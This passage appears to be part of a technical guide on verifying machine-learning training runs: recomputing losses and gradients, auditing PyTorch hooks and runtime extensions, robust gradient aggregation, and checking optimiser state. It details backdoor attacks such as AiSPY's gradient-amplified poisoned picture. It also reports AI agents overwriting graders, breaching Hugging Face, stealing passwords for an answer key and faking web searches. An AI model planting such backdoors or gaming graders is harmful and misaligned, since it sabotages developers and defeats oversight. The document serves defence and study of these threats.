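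A better check is to recompute the loss at a sample of steps, using a program that somebody else has written from the run specification. The program calculates the loss from the committed batch, the model weights and the dropout masks, without any of the original loss code, and the team compares the result with the loss the training program returned. Suppose the main loss is 0.3 and the training program secretly adds a backdoor loss of 2, weighting the two 0.7 and 0.3. It will return 0.81 where the check gives 0.3, a difference much too large to be rounding error. The gap narrows as the model learns the backdoor, so the sample should cover the whole run.

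Recomputing the loss takes one forward pass, which is about a third of the computation in a training step, so checking one step in 100 adds about 0.3%. If the attacker interferes with a tenth of the steps, a random sample of 44 steps has a 99% chance of including at least one that was tampered with.

An independent program can also expose unintentional mistakes. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a bug in the training of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One dataset showed a model behaving badly and then reporting itself. It was meant to teach only the reporting, but the bug gave all the model's turns a weight of 1 in the loss, so the new model learned the bad behaviour too. It became about twice as likely to continue harmful text written in its name as the earlier model Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and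 restarted training from before that dataset. A second loss program would have found the error only if the specification listed the correct weights and the program's author had not reused the faulty code.

Comparing values misses an attack that changes only the gradient. At w = 1, the one-weight model has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of −2. Suppose the altered code adds w to the loss and subtracts a copy of w's current value that the backward pass treats as a constant. The loss is still 0.5, but the gradient is now −1, so the next weight is 1.1 instead of 1.2. The team can detect this attack by also recomputing the gradient, which takes about as long as a training step.

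The team can also count the forward and backward passes in each step with a counter outside the loss code. This adds almost no computation and would reveal the extra passes in the blind attack. The specification has to state the expected number, because programs that discard and recompute activations make additional forward passes even without an attack.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a stricter version of this check. As PyTorch computes the loss, it records the operations in a computational graph, which it follows in reverse to get the gradients. An expert builds the graph from clean code, inspects it and signs it. The training program compares its own graph with the signed one at every step, since a backdoor can succeed even if the attack runs in only some steps. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, because malicious code can do the same arithmetic without calling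 them.

Their defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and can't alter the signed graph. They knew of no efficient way around it that would preserve the model's accuracy, but the design of some libraries creates a weakness. In the transformers repository, the code that computes the loss also runs the forward pass, so malicious code there could first replace a few examples in the batch with triggered ones. The graph would stay the same, because it records what happens to the parameters and not where the inputs came from. This is data poisoning inside the program, and it worked less well than the weighted sum on the two-digit task. Recomputing the loss from the committed batch would reveal it.

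| Check | Blind backdoor | Storage penalty | Replaced examples | Correct loss, wrong gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loss against ln C | Missed | Found if strong | Missed | Missed |
| Loss recomputed at sampled steps | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Passes counted | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed if it needs no extra pass |
| Graph compared at every step | Found | Found | Missed | Found |

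Recomputing the loss and comparing the graph therefore work well together. Code that can access the model might still edit the weights directly, which is another reason to hash them between updates.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a design that assumes a much stronger attacker, who controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage. A separate program on the same machine produces a record of the run, called a tape, for a verifier who knows the complete starting state. An honest trainer can always produce a valid tape, while a dishonest trainer's chance of escaping detection depends on how much computation goes into making the tape. The design also assumes that the training program can't imitate or modify the virtual machine the tape relies on, so the team still has to trust one piece of software.

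### When a grader supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, there may be no correct answer to compare the model's output with. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward. The update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests or another model that judges the result.

The model can influence what the grader sees. A coding model, for example, may be able to edit the tests, whereas an image classifier can't edit its labels during training. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended, and it can happen even if the code is exactly what the team approved.

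Training can quickly make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and that cheating always earns the reward while honest attempts earn it 20% of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its rewarded attempts, the odds of cheating rise fivefold every round. The cheating rate goes from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% in four rounds. Practical methods usually change the model less in each step, but they also make cheating more frequent.

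In *Steering RL Training*, a version of the open model Qwen could overwrite the code that graded it. It learned to cheat in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps, and then cheated in 79% of test attempts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in how tasks were specified. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

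Newer models don't necessarily cheat more. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating, which was less than any of its predecessors. The summary also describes more inventive cheating in other tests, where the model moved work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, or trained on the grader's test data.

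### What the laboratories have disclosed

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found signs that training had encouraged such behaviour. During one run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and the grader sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, assigned to recreate a program, exploited a vulnerability to access the original, copied the answer and received the reward.

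A reward can also favour something its designers haven't noticed, even when the model isn't cheating. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models started mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained them to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing those words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The mentions also spread to answers given without the personality setting. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so it developed the same problem.

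The goblins were harmless, but another faulty OpenAI reward made a model deceptive. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes the company as saying that a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of the web browser. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI said this accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release. An insider could plant a habit with the same sort of change, and it would look like an ordinary bug.

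Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar problems on a larger scale. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments (tasks with their files, tools and graders) for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings.

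Graders also received text that should have been withheld. Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company tries to keep that reasoning from affecting the reward, because a model that is rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing. In the risk report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimates that the reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in 5.1% of training attempts for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Several times, the company believed it had removed nearly all the leaks and then found more.

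To see how much harm faulty rewards can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, according to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model then broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, didn't misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

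The effect may depend on the model and the training method. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some of the tests.

### Checking the reward

The team should treat the grader as part of the run specification and hash its code or, if it is a model, its weights. The training program can also save the grader's exact input and the reward it returned for each attempt. A second machine can then regrade a sample of the attempts to detect altered rewards. Regrading wouldn't detect a badly designed grader, because the grader would return the same bad score each time.

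The grader should run on a separate machine from the model, with its own copy of the tests and its own clock, and collect only the finished answer. The model could not then change its reward by deleting or rewriting the tests in its workspace. This isolation also has to withstand a capable attacker, since OpenAI's agent got its answer by exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic has added a classifier to its higher-risk environments to detect attempts to probe or escape them.

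Even a fully isolated grader can reward a wrong answer if the model has access to the tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and the visible tests use 2 and 5. A program that returns 4 for 2, 10 for 5 and 0 for anything else passes both, but it fails a hidden test that uses 7. If the hidden tests also count towards the reward, the model may gradually learn to exploit them too, so the team should keep another set that never affects training.

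Hidden tests should look like ordinary tasks, because good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning, some models reasoned at length about whether they were in a test and what it would reward, and sometimes guessed wrong.

Before using an environment, the team can test the grader on answers whose correct scores are known. A correct solution should get full marks and an empty file should get none. If nobody can produce a correct solution, the team should remove the task, since Anthropic found that environments that can't be solved without cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

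Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the grader received, to check whether the model's reasoning leaked into them. If 5.1% of attempts leak, the 100 samples have a 99.5% chance of including at least one leak, but at a rate of 0.2% the chance is only 18%. For rarer leaks, it suggests changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and grading it again, which shouldn't change the reward by more than its normal variation. Redwood Research estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

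During the run, somebody should regularly read attempts that received high rewards, because successful cheats will be among them. If 2% of these attempts are cheats, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reader should check what the model did as well as its explanation, because in the experiments with open models, adding a penalty for straying too far from the starting model led models to cheat while reasoning about an honest solution.

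OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Reading single answers would probably not have exposed the problem with the reward, since one goblin looks like a harmless joke. The team can use the same method on any habit, but only after noticing it.

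Automated monitors can check far more attempts than people can, but people still have to act on the alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Requiring a second person to approve each dismissal would make this less likely, but it would also slow reviewers who were already struggling to keep up.

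When a monitor detects a cheat, the team can penalise the attempt or leave it out of the update. A penalty teaches the model to avoid detection, which it may do by cheating in ways the monitor can't detect. Leaving the attempt out puts less pressure on the model to evade the monitor, but undetected cheats still earn reward. If the model has already learned to cheat, and the team has kept a checkpoint from before it did, the team can return to that checkpoint and repair the environment before resuming training, as Anthropic did in February.

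## Checking the backward pass and the combined gradient

An attacker can change what the network learns even when the loss is correct. The gradients from the backward pass stay in memory until the optimiser, the code that applies the update rule, reads them. Software that can write to this memory can steer the update, and the batch hashes and recomputed loss will still match.

### Where the gradients sit

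At each layer, the backward pass uses the gradient for the layer's output to compute the gradient for the layer's weights and passes a new gradient back to the previous layer.

Suppose a model with two weights computes v·(w·x), with x = 2, w = 2, v = 0.5 and target 3. The first layer gives 4 and the second gives 2. With the same loss as before, the gradient for the prediction is 2 − 3 = −1. The gradient for v is −1 × 4 = −4. The program then passes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 back to the first layer, where the gradient for w is −0.5 × 2 = −1. If somebody doubles the −0.5 on the way, the gradient for w doubles too, as would the gradients for any earlier layers.

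PyTorch stores each parameter's gradient in the parameter's `.grad` field. Each backward pass adds to this field until the script clears it, so a team can split a large batch into parts and update the parameters only once. The accumulated gradients may therefore stay in memory for several backward passes before the optimiser reads them.

Developers often need to run code at this point, for instance to log gradients or scale them down. PyTorch lets them register a hook, a function that it calls when a certain event occurs. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.Tensor.register_post_accumulate_grad_hook* describes a hook that runs as soon as a parameter's gradient is complete and can change both the gradient and the parameter. In the page's example, three weights start at 0 with gradients of 1, 2 and 3. The hook changes the weights to −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03 during the backward pass, before any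 optimiser has run.

Other hooks apply to a whole layer or to every layer. The global hooks run before a layer's own hooks, according to a copy of PyTorch's documentation published by Deepchecks. A post on PyTorch's developer forum lists more hooks in PyTorch's underlying C++ code, including one that runs when the backward pass has finished.

Runtimes also accept extensions, packages that add support for a new chip or make the computation faster. Extensions need direct access to the numbers in memory, because copying the data to a protected area would slow them down. Rahaman and colleagues found that the training version of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for running models, gives extensions the widest access, letting them read and change all the gradients just before the update. In PyTorch, code has to go through the hooks. In NVIDIA's TensorRT, which only runs finished models, a plugin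 receives just the inputs it declares.

### Amplifying a single poisoned picture

In July 2026, Rahaman and colleagues published AiSPY, an attack that uses such an extension to plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. It needs a malicious extension, which can arrive like any other compromised package, and an accomplice who can add a picture to the training data. The two share a secret number in advance. The attack then works as follows:

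1. The accomplice adds a trigger to a picture, labels it with the class he wants, and covers it with a faint noise pattern generated from the secret number.
2. During training, the extension checks every picture for the pattern.
3. When it finds a match, it subtracts the pattern, so that the network learns the trigger instead.
4. It stores the picture and inserts a copy into each of the next 200 batches.
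5. It multiplies the gradients of those batches by 5.

Suppose a four-pixel picture has the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), and the pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1) at a strength of 0.05. The marked picture is then (0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.35). The extension multiplies each pixel by the matching number in the pattern, adds up the results and divides by 4, which gives 0 for the original and 0.05 for the marked version. Real pictures don't cancel out this exactly, but a CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, so chance matches mostly average out. The extension still found 92% to 96% of marked pictures after random cropping and colour changes.

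The table gives the attack success rates when the training set contains one poisoned picture. The network was ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and the trigger was either a white square or a warping of the picture too slight for people to see.

| Dataset | Square | Square, amplified | Warping | Warping, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
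| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The paper's introduction claims a success rate of more than 97% on all three datasets, but its results support that only for CIFAR-10. Success rates on two larger networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, were 90% to 97%. When the accomplice could poison 10% of the data, amplification mattered much less, raising the success rate for warping on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 99.3%.

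Rahaman and colleagues first simulated the attack in Python and then built it into ONNX Runtime. The success rates for the white square differed by at most 0.1 points between the two versions. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 2%. The ONNX Runtime test shows that the attack works in a real runtime, but it isn't an independent replication, because both versions started from the same trained model and used the same seed and data.

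### What the 20% refers to

The paper explains the success rates with an "effective poisoning ratio", which multiplies the share of poisoned data by the number of repeats and the gradient factor:

0.02% × 200 × 5 = 20%

The paper defines the first figure as a share of the whole dataset, but 0.02% is too high for a single picture. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one picture is 0.002% of them, and the formula gives only 2%. One picture is 0.02% of the 5,000 pictures in each class, so the paper may have counted only the target class. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures, reaching 20% of the full dataset would take about 51,000 repeats.

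Even 2% is probably too high. In the paper's pseudocode, the extension multiplies the gradient of the whole batch by 5, including the ordinary pictures. With batches of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches. If 200 of them contain a copy of the poisoned picture, the copies make up about 0.4% of the training signal without scaling and about 0.65% with it, assuming all pictures have gradients of similar size. The measured success rates don't depend on the formula, but they suggest that repetition contributes more to the attack's success than scaling does.

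### The defences that missed it

Data filters look for groups of unusual training examples, so they can miss a single poisoned picture. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with the white square, the filters SPECTRE and TED detected 98% and 100% of the poisoned pictures. They detected none when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, or when only one picture was.

Three defences that examine the trained model also failed against the warping trigger. On CIFAR-10, STRIP flagged 11.5% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 68.8% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, found nothing unusual. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, but the backdoor still worked 97.9% of the time. These results are largely due to the choice of trigger, because its inventors designed the warping to evade all three defences, and amplification doesn't hide a white-square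 trigger from them.

Malware scanners did not meaningfully flag the extension, since their public rules don't cover this kind of attack. A detector using timing and activation statistics from each layer did no better than guessing. A comparison of the finished models' structure also found no difference, because the extension leaves behind only the changed weights.

### Adding noise and leaking the settings

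Rahaman and colleagues also used access to the gradients to make models slightly less accurate. Late in training, when the true gradients are small, the extension adds random noise to them. In nine combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 points, with an average of 1.4. An engineer could easily blame such a drop on poor settings.

The paper's settings suggest that this noise can be distinguished from normal variation, although the paper describes it as indistinguishable. In eight of the nine combinations, the attack began when the gradient's length fell below a set fraction of its peak. By the paper's formula, the noise was then at least 10 times as large as the normal spread of the gradient's values. A log of the gradient's length over the run would probably have shown a jump.

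Another version leaks the training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Companies often keep these secret because finding good ones takes many trial runs. If the company is going to publish the weights, the extension hides the settings in tiny changes to thousands of them. If outsiders can only query the model, the extension trains it to answer a few harmless-looking questions with code words.

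Both methods recovered every setting from language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The changes to the weights survived further training and the removal of half the weights, whereas the code words began to fade after ten epochs of clean training. Checking gradients wouldn't reveal the changes to the weights, because the extension makes them after training ends. To detect them, the team would have to compare the final weights with those produced by the last update.

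### Finding a tampered gradient

The quickest check is to list all active hooks and extensions and compare them with the run specification. The list has to cover hooks on single parameters and layers, global hooks, the C++ engine and every library loaded into the process. The program should repeat the check at random steps, because code can register a hook and remove it moments later.

The list won't show whether someone has edited a library to change gradients directly, as former ByteDance employees allege happened with gradient clipping. Malicious code in the same process could also falsify the list, and an approved extension could misuse its access. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a trusted layer that gives each extension only the access it needs. They haven't built one, and they point out that legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones.

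Recomputing the gradient is a much stronger check. A second machine takes the weights from before a step, recreates the committed batch and dropout masks, and runs the forward and backward passes. It needs a different runtime from the training machine and must share no extensions with it. A team that already checks activations against a slow reference can extend that reference to the backward pass, which roughly triples the work on each checked step.

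The comparison should cover both length and direction. If the correct gradient is (−4, −1) and the recorded one is (−20, −5), both point in the same direction, so a test of direction alone would miss the factor of 5. Adam would largely cancel that factor if it applied at every step, because Adam divides by the gradient's usual size. But if the factor applies only to chosen batches, it gives those batches more influence.

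An inserted picture also changes the direction of the average gradient. Suppose a batch of 128 has an average gradient of length 1, and the inserted picture's gradient has length 10 and is at right angles to it. The average then shifts by about 10/129, or 8%. In a batch of 4,096 it would shift by only 0.2%, which could fall within the tolerance for rounding error.

If 200 of every 391 batches contain copies, checking ten random steps would catch at least one affected batch 99.9% of the time. But as with dropout masks, a random sample would probably miss an attack confined to a few steps.

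Counting the examples in each batch takes much less computation. The team can add an extra parameter z, fixed at 0, to the loss of every example. If a batch should have 128 examples and the program divides the sum of their losses by a fixed 128, the gradient for z should be exactly 1. One inserted copy raises it to 129/128, or about 1.008, and also multiplying the gradients by 5 raises it to about 5.04. An attacker who knows about z can evade this check by leaving its gradient unchanged, or by replacing an ordinary picture instead of adding one.

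The program can detect changes made after the backward pass by comparing a fingerprint of the gradients taken when the pass ends with one taken when the optimiser reads them. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 gigabytes of gradients in bfloat16, which a GPU can read in 7 milliseconds at 2 terabytes a second. Clipping and averaging legitimately change the gradients, so the program has to check each of those steps separately. Fingerprints would reveal AiSPY's scaling but not its inserted pictures, which affect the gradient before the first fingerprint.

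### If the attacker can recognise the test

AiSPY can read step numbers and batch positions. A similar extension could behave normally whenever it detected a test, for example because tests ran every thousandth step or because no update followed them.

The team can avoid this by waiting until the steps have run before choosing which ones to check. The training program stores the weights and gradients for a short stretch of steps and publishes their hashes. A random number drawn afterwards determines which step the second machine recomputes, and by then the attacker can't change the recorded gradient. He could still record the correct gradient and give the optimiser a different one, so the team also has to check that the weights changed by the right amount.

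### Averaging gradients from many machines

When several machines split a batch and average their gradients, one bad gradient can spoil the update for all of them. Suppose three workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 for the same weight, and a fourth sends −10. The mean is −1.75, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The fourth worker can produce any mean by changing the value it sends. For example, sending −23 makes the mean −5.

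The median of the four values is 0.95, close to what the other three workers sent. Rules that limit the influence of a few bad workers are called robust aggregation, and a worker that may send anything is called Byzantine.

The trimmed mean is one such rule. For each parameter, the program sorts the workers' values, discards the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest. With b = 1, it discards −10 and 1.1 and averages 0.9 and 1.0, which again gives 0.95.

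If at most b workers are bad and more than half are honest, every value left after discarding the b largest and b smallest lies within the range of the honest ones. A bad value above all the honest ones could survive only if the b values discarded from the top were at least as large, and therefore also bad, which would require b + 1 bad workers. The same argument applies at the bottom.

The rule also discards useful information. If five workers send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 because only the last has an example of a rare disease, the mean is 1 but the trimmed mean is 0, so the model learns nothing about the disease from that step. Trimming also requires more communication. Machines normally add gradients together as they pass them along, so none of them has to receive every worker's values. A trimmed mean requires all of those values, which comes to 14 terabytes per step for 1,000 workers with 14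 gigabytes each.

Robust aggregation doesn't help if all the workers run the same compromised software. Workers in a company's own cluster usually have the same packages installed, so a malicious extension would probably be on every machine, leaving no honest majority for the aggregation to rely on.

The team should also check that the gradients were averaged correctly. After the workers have committed to their gradients, it can draw a random vector r and have each worker report r·g, the dot product of r and its gradient g. The average of these numbers should equal the dot product of r and the combined gradient, apart from rounding. For example, if two workers have gradients (1, 2) and (3, 0), the combined gradient is (2, 1). With r = (1, −1), the workers report −1 and 3, which average to 1, and r·(2, 1) is also 1. This check detects a wrong average but not a false gradient sent by a worker.

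### Small deviations that survive trimming

Bad workers can get around a trimmed mean by agreeing on a value that an honest worker might have sent. Suppose six honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and three bad ones all send 0.75. With b = 3, the program keeps 0.75, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.88, while the honest values average 1.0. The bad values don't look suspicious, because the honest 0.7 is further from the middle.

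A loss of 12% slows training only a little. But as the model converges, the average gradient shrinks while the differences between batches remain. If every value in the example is 0.9 lower, the honest average is 0.1 and the trimmed mean is −0.02, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. Baruch and colleagues described an attack of this kind in 2019. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to test a newer defence.

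Averaging each worker's gradients over time makes the bad workers' deviation easier to see. In the example, the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.18, which falls to about 0.018 when each worker's values are averaged over 100 steps with independent batches. The bad workers' averages stay 0.25 below the true mean. This works less well if the workers have different kinds of data, because honest differences then persist too. Researchers are still developing robust rules. *Giskard* (2026), for example, combines a robust rule with privacy protection for large decentralised networks.

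### Training over the open internet

These attacks matter most when strangers contribute the computing power. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that scores such contributors and pays them according to how useful their updates are. Gauntlet was used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, in a run that anyone could join without approval.

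*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each contributor trains alone for 30 steps, then sends a compressed version of the change in its weights. A validator applies some of these changes to the model and measures how much each one lowers the loss. It also compares the improvement on the data it assigned to the contributor with the improvement on other data. A contributor whose change helps more on the other data gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.

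The system scales the selected updates relative to their median length and takes a plain mean. In the four-worker example, the median length is 1.05. Cutting −10 to −1.05 would change the mean from −1.75 to 0.49, which at least has the right sign. The validator should also reject an update like −10 because it raises the loss. It would be less likely to catch a backdoor, which can leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

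*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributor machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each worker holds only some of the layers and updates them with its own gradients. Every 20 steps, workers with the same layers average 5% of their weights. Only the operator's machines compute the averages, and the system verifies contributors' software when they join.

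The average gives more weight to workers that have processed more examples, and each worker reports its own count, so an inflated count would give a worker more influence unless another check caught it. Suppose three workers report 100 examples each and send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, while a fourth sends 0.5 and falsely reports 700. The average falls to 0.65, compared with 0.875 if all four had reported the same number.

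Splitting the layers between machines creates a problem that robust averaging can't solve, because each worker sends its activations forward to the next group of layers, and gradients back to the previous one, without averaging them first. An error can grow as it passes through later layers, so an honest worker further along may appear to have caused it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues put trusted verifiers between the groups of layers. Each verifier keeps a running average of normal activations and gradients and measures how far each new message is from it. It flags a message if this distance is too far from the median distance. For example, if the middle half of normal distances lies between 0.08 and 0.12, with a median of 0.10, the usual rule allows distances within 0.06 of the median (1.5 times the width of that range) and flags anything above 0.16. The system bans a worker after five violations,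 or immediately if the deviation is extreme.

The verifiers' F-scores were consistently above 90% in training runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 workers. The method assumes that the verifiers and the first and last layers can be trusted, that all workers are honest during a warm-up period, and that fewer than half the workers in any group are malicious. Checking only a random sample of messages wasn't enough, because some attacks damaged the model within a few steps.

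The verifiers were better at catching attacks that raised the loss a lot, and weaker attacks sometimes went undetected. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that undetected workers have little effect on convergence. This is reassuring about sabotage but not about backdoors, since a model can converge normally and still contain one.

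## Checking the parameter update and saved checkpoints

After the processors combine their gradients, the optimiser updates the weights using the combined gradient, a few settings and averages stored from earlier steps. An attacker who alters the settings or the averages can therefore turn a correct gradient into a wrong update. Every checkpoint also stores the averages, so anyone who can edit a saved file can alter them while the run is stopped.

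### What the optimiser state stores

The simplest optimiser with a memory uses momentum. It keeps one running total, u, for each weight:

u ← μu + g

w ← w − ηu

Here g is the gradient, and μ, usually 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. In the one-weight model with η = 0.1, the first gradient is −2, so u is −2 and the weight goes from 1 to 1.2. The second gradient is −1.2, so u becomes 0.9 × (−2) − 1.2 = −3, and the weight reaches the correct 1.5. The gradient is now zero, but at the next step u is still 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so the weight overshoots to 1.77.

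Adam stores two averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and one step counter, t. AdamW, a common version for language models, also applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − η·(m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λw)

Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay strength. Both averages start at zero, and the third line corrects for that. A gradient's share of m halves about every 7 steps, but its share of v takes 693 steps to halve, so tampering with v can affect training for thousands of steps.

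### How a correct gradient gives a wrong update

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.5 for a long time, so that m = 0.5 and v = 0.25. With η = 0.001 and no weight decay, the weight moves by 0.001 at each step. The table shows the next step after various changes, when the gradient is still correctly computed as 0.5.

| Change | Next step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| Learning rate multiplied by 10 | 0.01 |
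| Sign of m flipped | 0.0008 in the wrong direction |
| v set to zero | 0.032 |
| v multiplied by 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| Step counter reset | 0.0003 |

The clipping threshold protects v from large gradients. If someone raises the threshold and a hardware fault then produces a single gradient of 1,000, the weight moves by about 0.03 over the next few dozen steps. After that, v is about 1,000 instead of 0.25, so ordinary updates are less than 2% of their normal size. It takes about 7,200 steps for them to return to half their normal size.

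Other changes leave the model accurate but easier to attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports how an image classifier's accuracy varied when only the weight decay (λ) changed. At λ = 0.000004, the classifier was right on 87% of ordinary pictures and 41% of pictures that an attacker had altered using a different model. At λ = 0.0002, it was right on 94% and 0%. The paper's aim was to find good settings, but an insider could use the same numbers to make a harmful change look like an improvement.

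The learning rate affects how long a backdoor lasts. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) found that no backdoor survived later training when the rate rose from 0.005 to 0.5. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found that higher learning rates for honest participants weakened four published attacks. An insider could therefore preserve a backdoor by lowering the rate, and the only visible sign would be slower training.

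Momentum also matters when some workers are hostile. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), an image classifier under attack reached 82.7% accuracy when each new gradient had a weight of 0.3 in a worker's running average. Accuracy was 51.0% at a weight of 0.03, which smooths more, and 73.4% with no averaging, so a reviewer can't assume that more smoothing is safer.

### Adam's first-step test

Adam's first step is easy to predict. The averages start at zero, so after one gradient m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². The correction divides them by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives back g and g². Without weight decay, the weight therefore moves by the amount given in *MineGrad* (2026):

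η·g/(|g| + ε)

With η = 0.001, a gradient of 0.5 moves its weight by 0.00099999998, and a gradient of 0.0005 moves its weight by 0.00099998. Both moves are about 0.001, although the first gradient is a thousand times larger. The team can compare the weights before and after the first step and investigate any that moved by a different amount or in the same direction as their gradients.

Suppose an attacker has planted m = 0.001 for the weight with the gradient of 0.0005. The new m is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00095, and the correction raises it to 0.0095. The weight then moves by 0.001 × 0.0095/0.0005 = 0.019, which is 19 times as far as it should. Planting v = 0.25 for the other weight would shrink its step to about 0.00003, so steps that are too small are suspicious too. Unlike a changed learning rate, which affects every weight, a planted average affects only the weights the attacker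 chose.

The test needs some care:

- Weight decay adds ηλw to the step. For a weight of 1 and λ = 0.01, this is 0.00001.
- Many runs raise the learning rate gradually from zero. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the first step had a rate of zero, so no weight should have moved. At the second step, Adam's formula limits each movement to 1.0014 times that step's rate, plus weight decay.
- The comparison needs float32 weights. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so a step of 0.001 disappears in rounding.

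The test can't detect a changed β₁, β₂ or clipping threshold, because their effects cancel out at the first step. It also can't detect changes an attacker makes later.

### Recomputing later updates

For later steps, the team can recompute the update from the logged gradient, the previous weights and the stored averages. This takes a few operations per weight, far fewer than the forward and backward passes, but the training program has to save all those numbers. The team should take the settings for the recomputation from the run specification, because the training program's log could contain altered ones.

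Each weight's update depends only on its own numbers and a few shared settings, so the team can save storage by checking only a random sample of weights. A sample of 10,000 would reveal a wrong learning rate immediately, but it would probably miss a change to 86,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, because it has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

When several processors hold full copies of the model, their weights and optimiser state should match after each update, so they can also compare hashes of these. Altenbernd and colleagues cite earlier advice to do this in deterministic training. The flipped updates alleged at ByteDance occurred on only some processes, so this check would have exposed them at the first affected step. The check misses any error that enters before the gradients are combined, because every copy then receives the same wrong gradient. It also doesn't work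 for parts of the state that only one processor stores.

### Published attacks on the update

Little research covers this step. Most published attacks influence the update through the gradients or the data, and there seems to be no detailed study of an attacker who edits Adam's moving averages in a checkpoint.

The closest attack, in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), uses the optimiser state without changing it. The attacker replaces the combined gradient just before AdamW reads it. The forged gradient has to stay within the clipping threshold, so the attacker uses AdamW's moment estimates, m and v, to find the permitted gradient whose update is closest to the one they want.

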